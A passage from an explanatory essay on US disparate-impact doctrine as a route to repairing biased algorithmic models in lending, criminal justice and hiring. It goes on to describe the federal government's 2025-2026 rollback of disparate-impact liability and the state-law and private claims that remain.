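US civil rights law has long provided one way to force a repair without first proving what caused the disparity. Under disparate impact doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Bains explains in *When Machines Discriminate* that such a practice is lawful only if it serves a substantial and important interest and the system could not be designed in a less discriminatory way. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a similar "effects test" that applied to lenders until this year.

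For a learned system, the test is a reason to search for alternative models. Work on model multiplicity suggests that many models are often about equally accurate. Suppose a lender has two models, each with an AUC of 0.70. The first rejects 45 percent of Black applicants and 25 percent of white applicants, and the second rejects 38 and 27 percent, respectively. The lender would find it hard to justify using the first, and nobody would have to establish whether its larger gap came from a particular input or from an arbitrary choice during training.

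The search is less useful when the label is biased, because models are then judged "equally accurate" by how well they predict the wrong outcome. Isley and colleagues' rubric model was both fairer and better at predicting the true scores, but a university that compared the models on biased scores would have judged it less effective. How strictly a court reads "equally" also matters. The fairness-adjusted version of PATTERN ranked prisoners with an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.78, and a prison system could argue that even this small loss disqualifies it.

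### Legal limits on repairs

The federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact liability since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from the rules for organizations it funds, which include many police departments and courts. The change matters more because only the government could enforce those rules, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under them.

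The Department of Justice argues that Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids only intentional discrimination. It also argues that liability for unequal results pushes organizations to consider race and treat groups differently to avoid lawsuits. Bains disputes that reasoning, arguing that disparate impact doctrine differs from affirmative action because it targets barriers that serve no sufficient purpose.

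The legal risk is greatest for repairs that use a person's race directly, such as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's adjusted inputs or a separate threshold for each race. A government that uses race this way must satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the policy is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court called that standard "daunting" in its 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions.

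A new label, or a rule that drops drug arrests for everyone, is legally safer because it treats people the same way regardless of race. It is also less precise, because if police over-arrest Black people for drugs, dropping those arrests discards accurate information about white defendants along with inflated information about Black defendants. The legal position is less clear when a court chooses one race-blind tool over another because it has a smaller racial gap. A critic could call that racial balancing, while a supporter could reply that the chosen tool applies the same formula to everyone.

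Other agencies have followed the Justice Department. The Department of Transportation removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules, and *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Education Department made a similar change for schools in July. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended disparate-impact liability under the federal law against credit discrimination. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the Bureau's change on October 29.

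In employment, the government has narrowed disparate-impact doctrine through a legal opinion, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (June 2026). Under the opinion, claimants would have to show that a specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. An applicant rejected by a secret model would struggle to do either. The opinion also lists criminal-background checks among the practices employers may use if they are reasonable or serve a valid business purpose, so biased arrest records could affect hiring as well as bail.

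Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Employers who stop testing will have less information for finding these faults, including ones they could repair without using race.

The older protections still exist. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion neither amends the employment statute nor ends private and state-law claims. In lending, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible under the federal Fair Housing Act and in states such as New Jersey. A lender in such a state could therefore comply with the new federal credit rule and still have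 to replace its model under state law.
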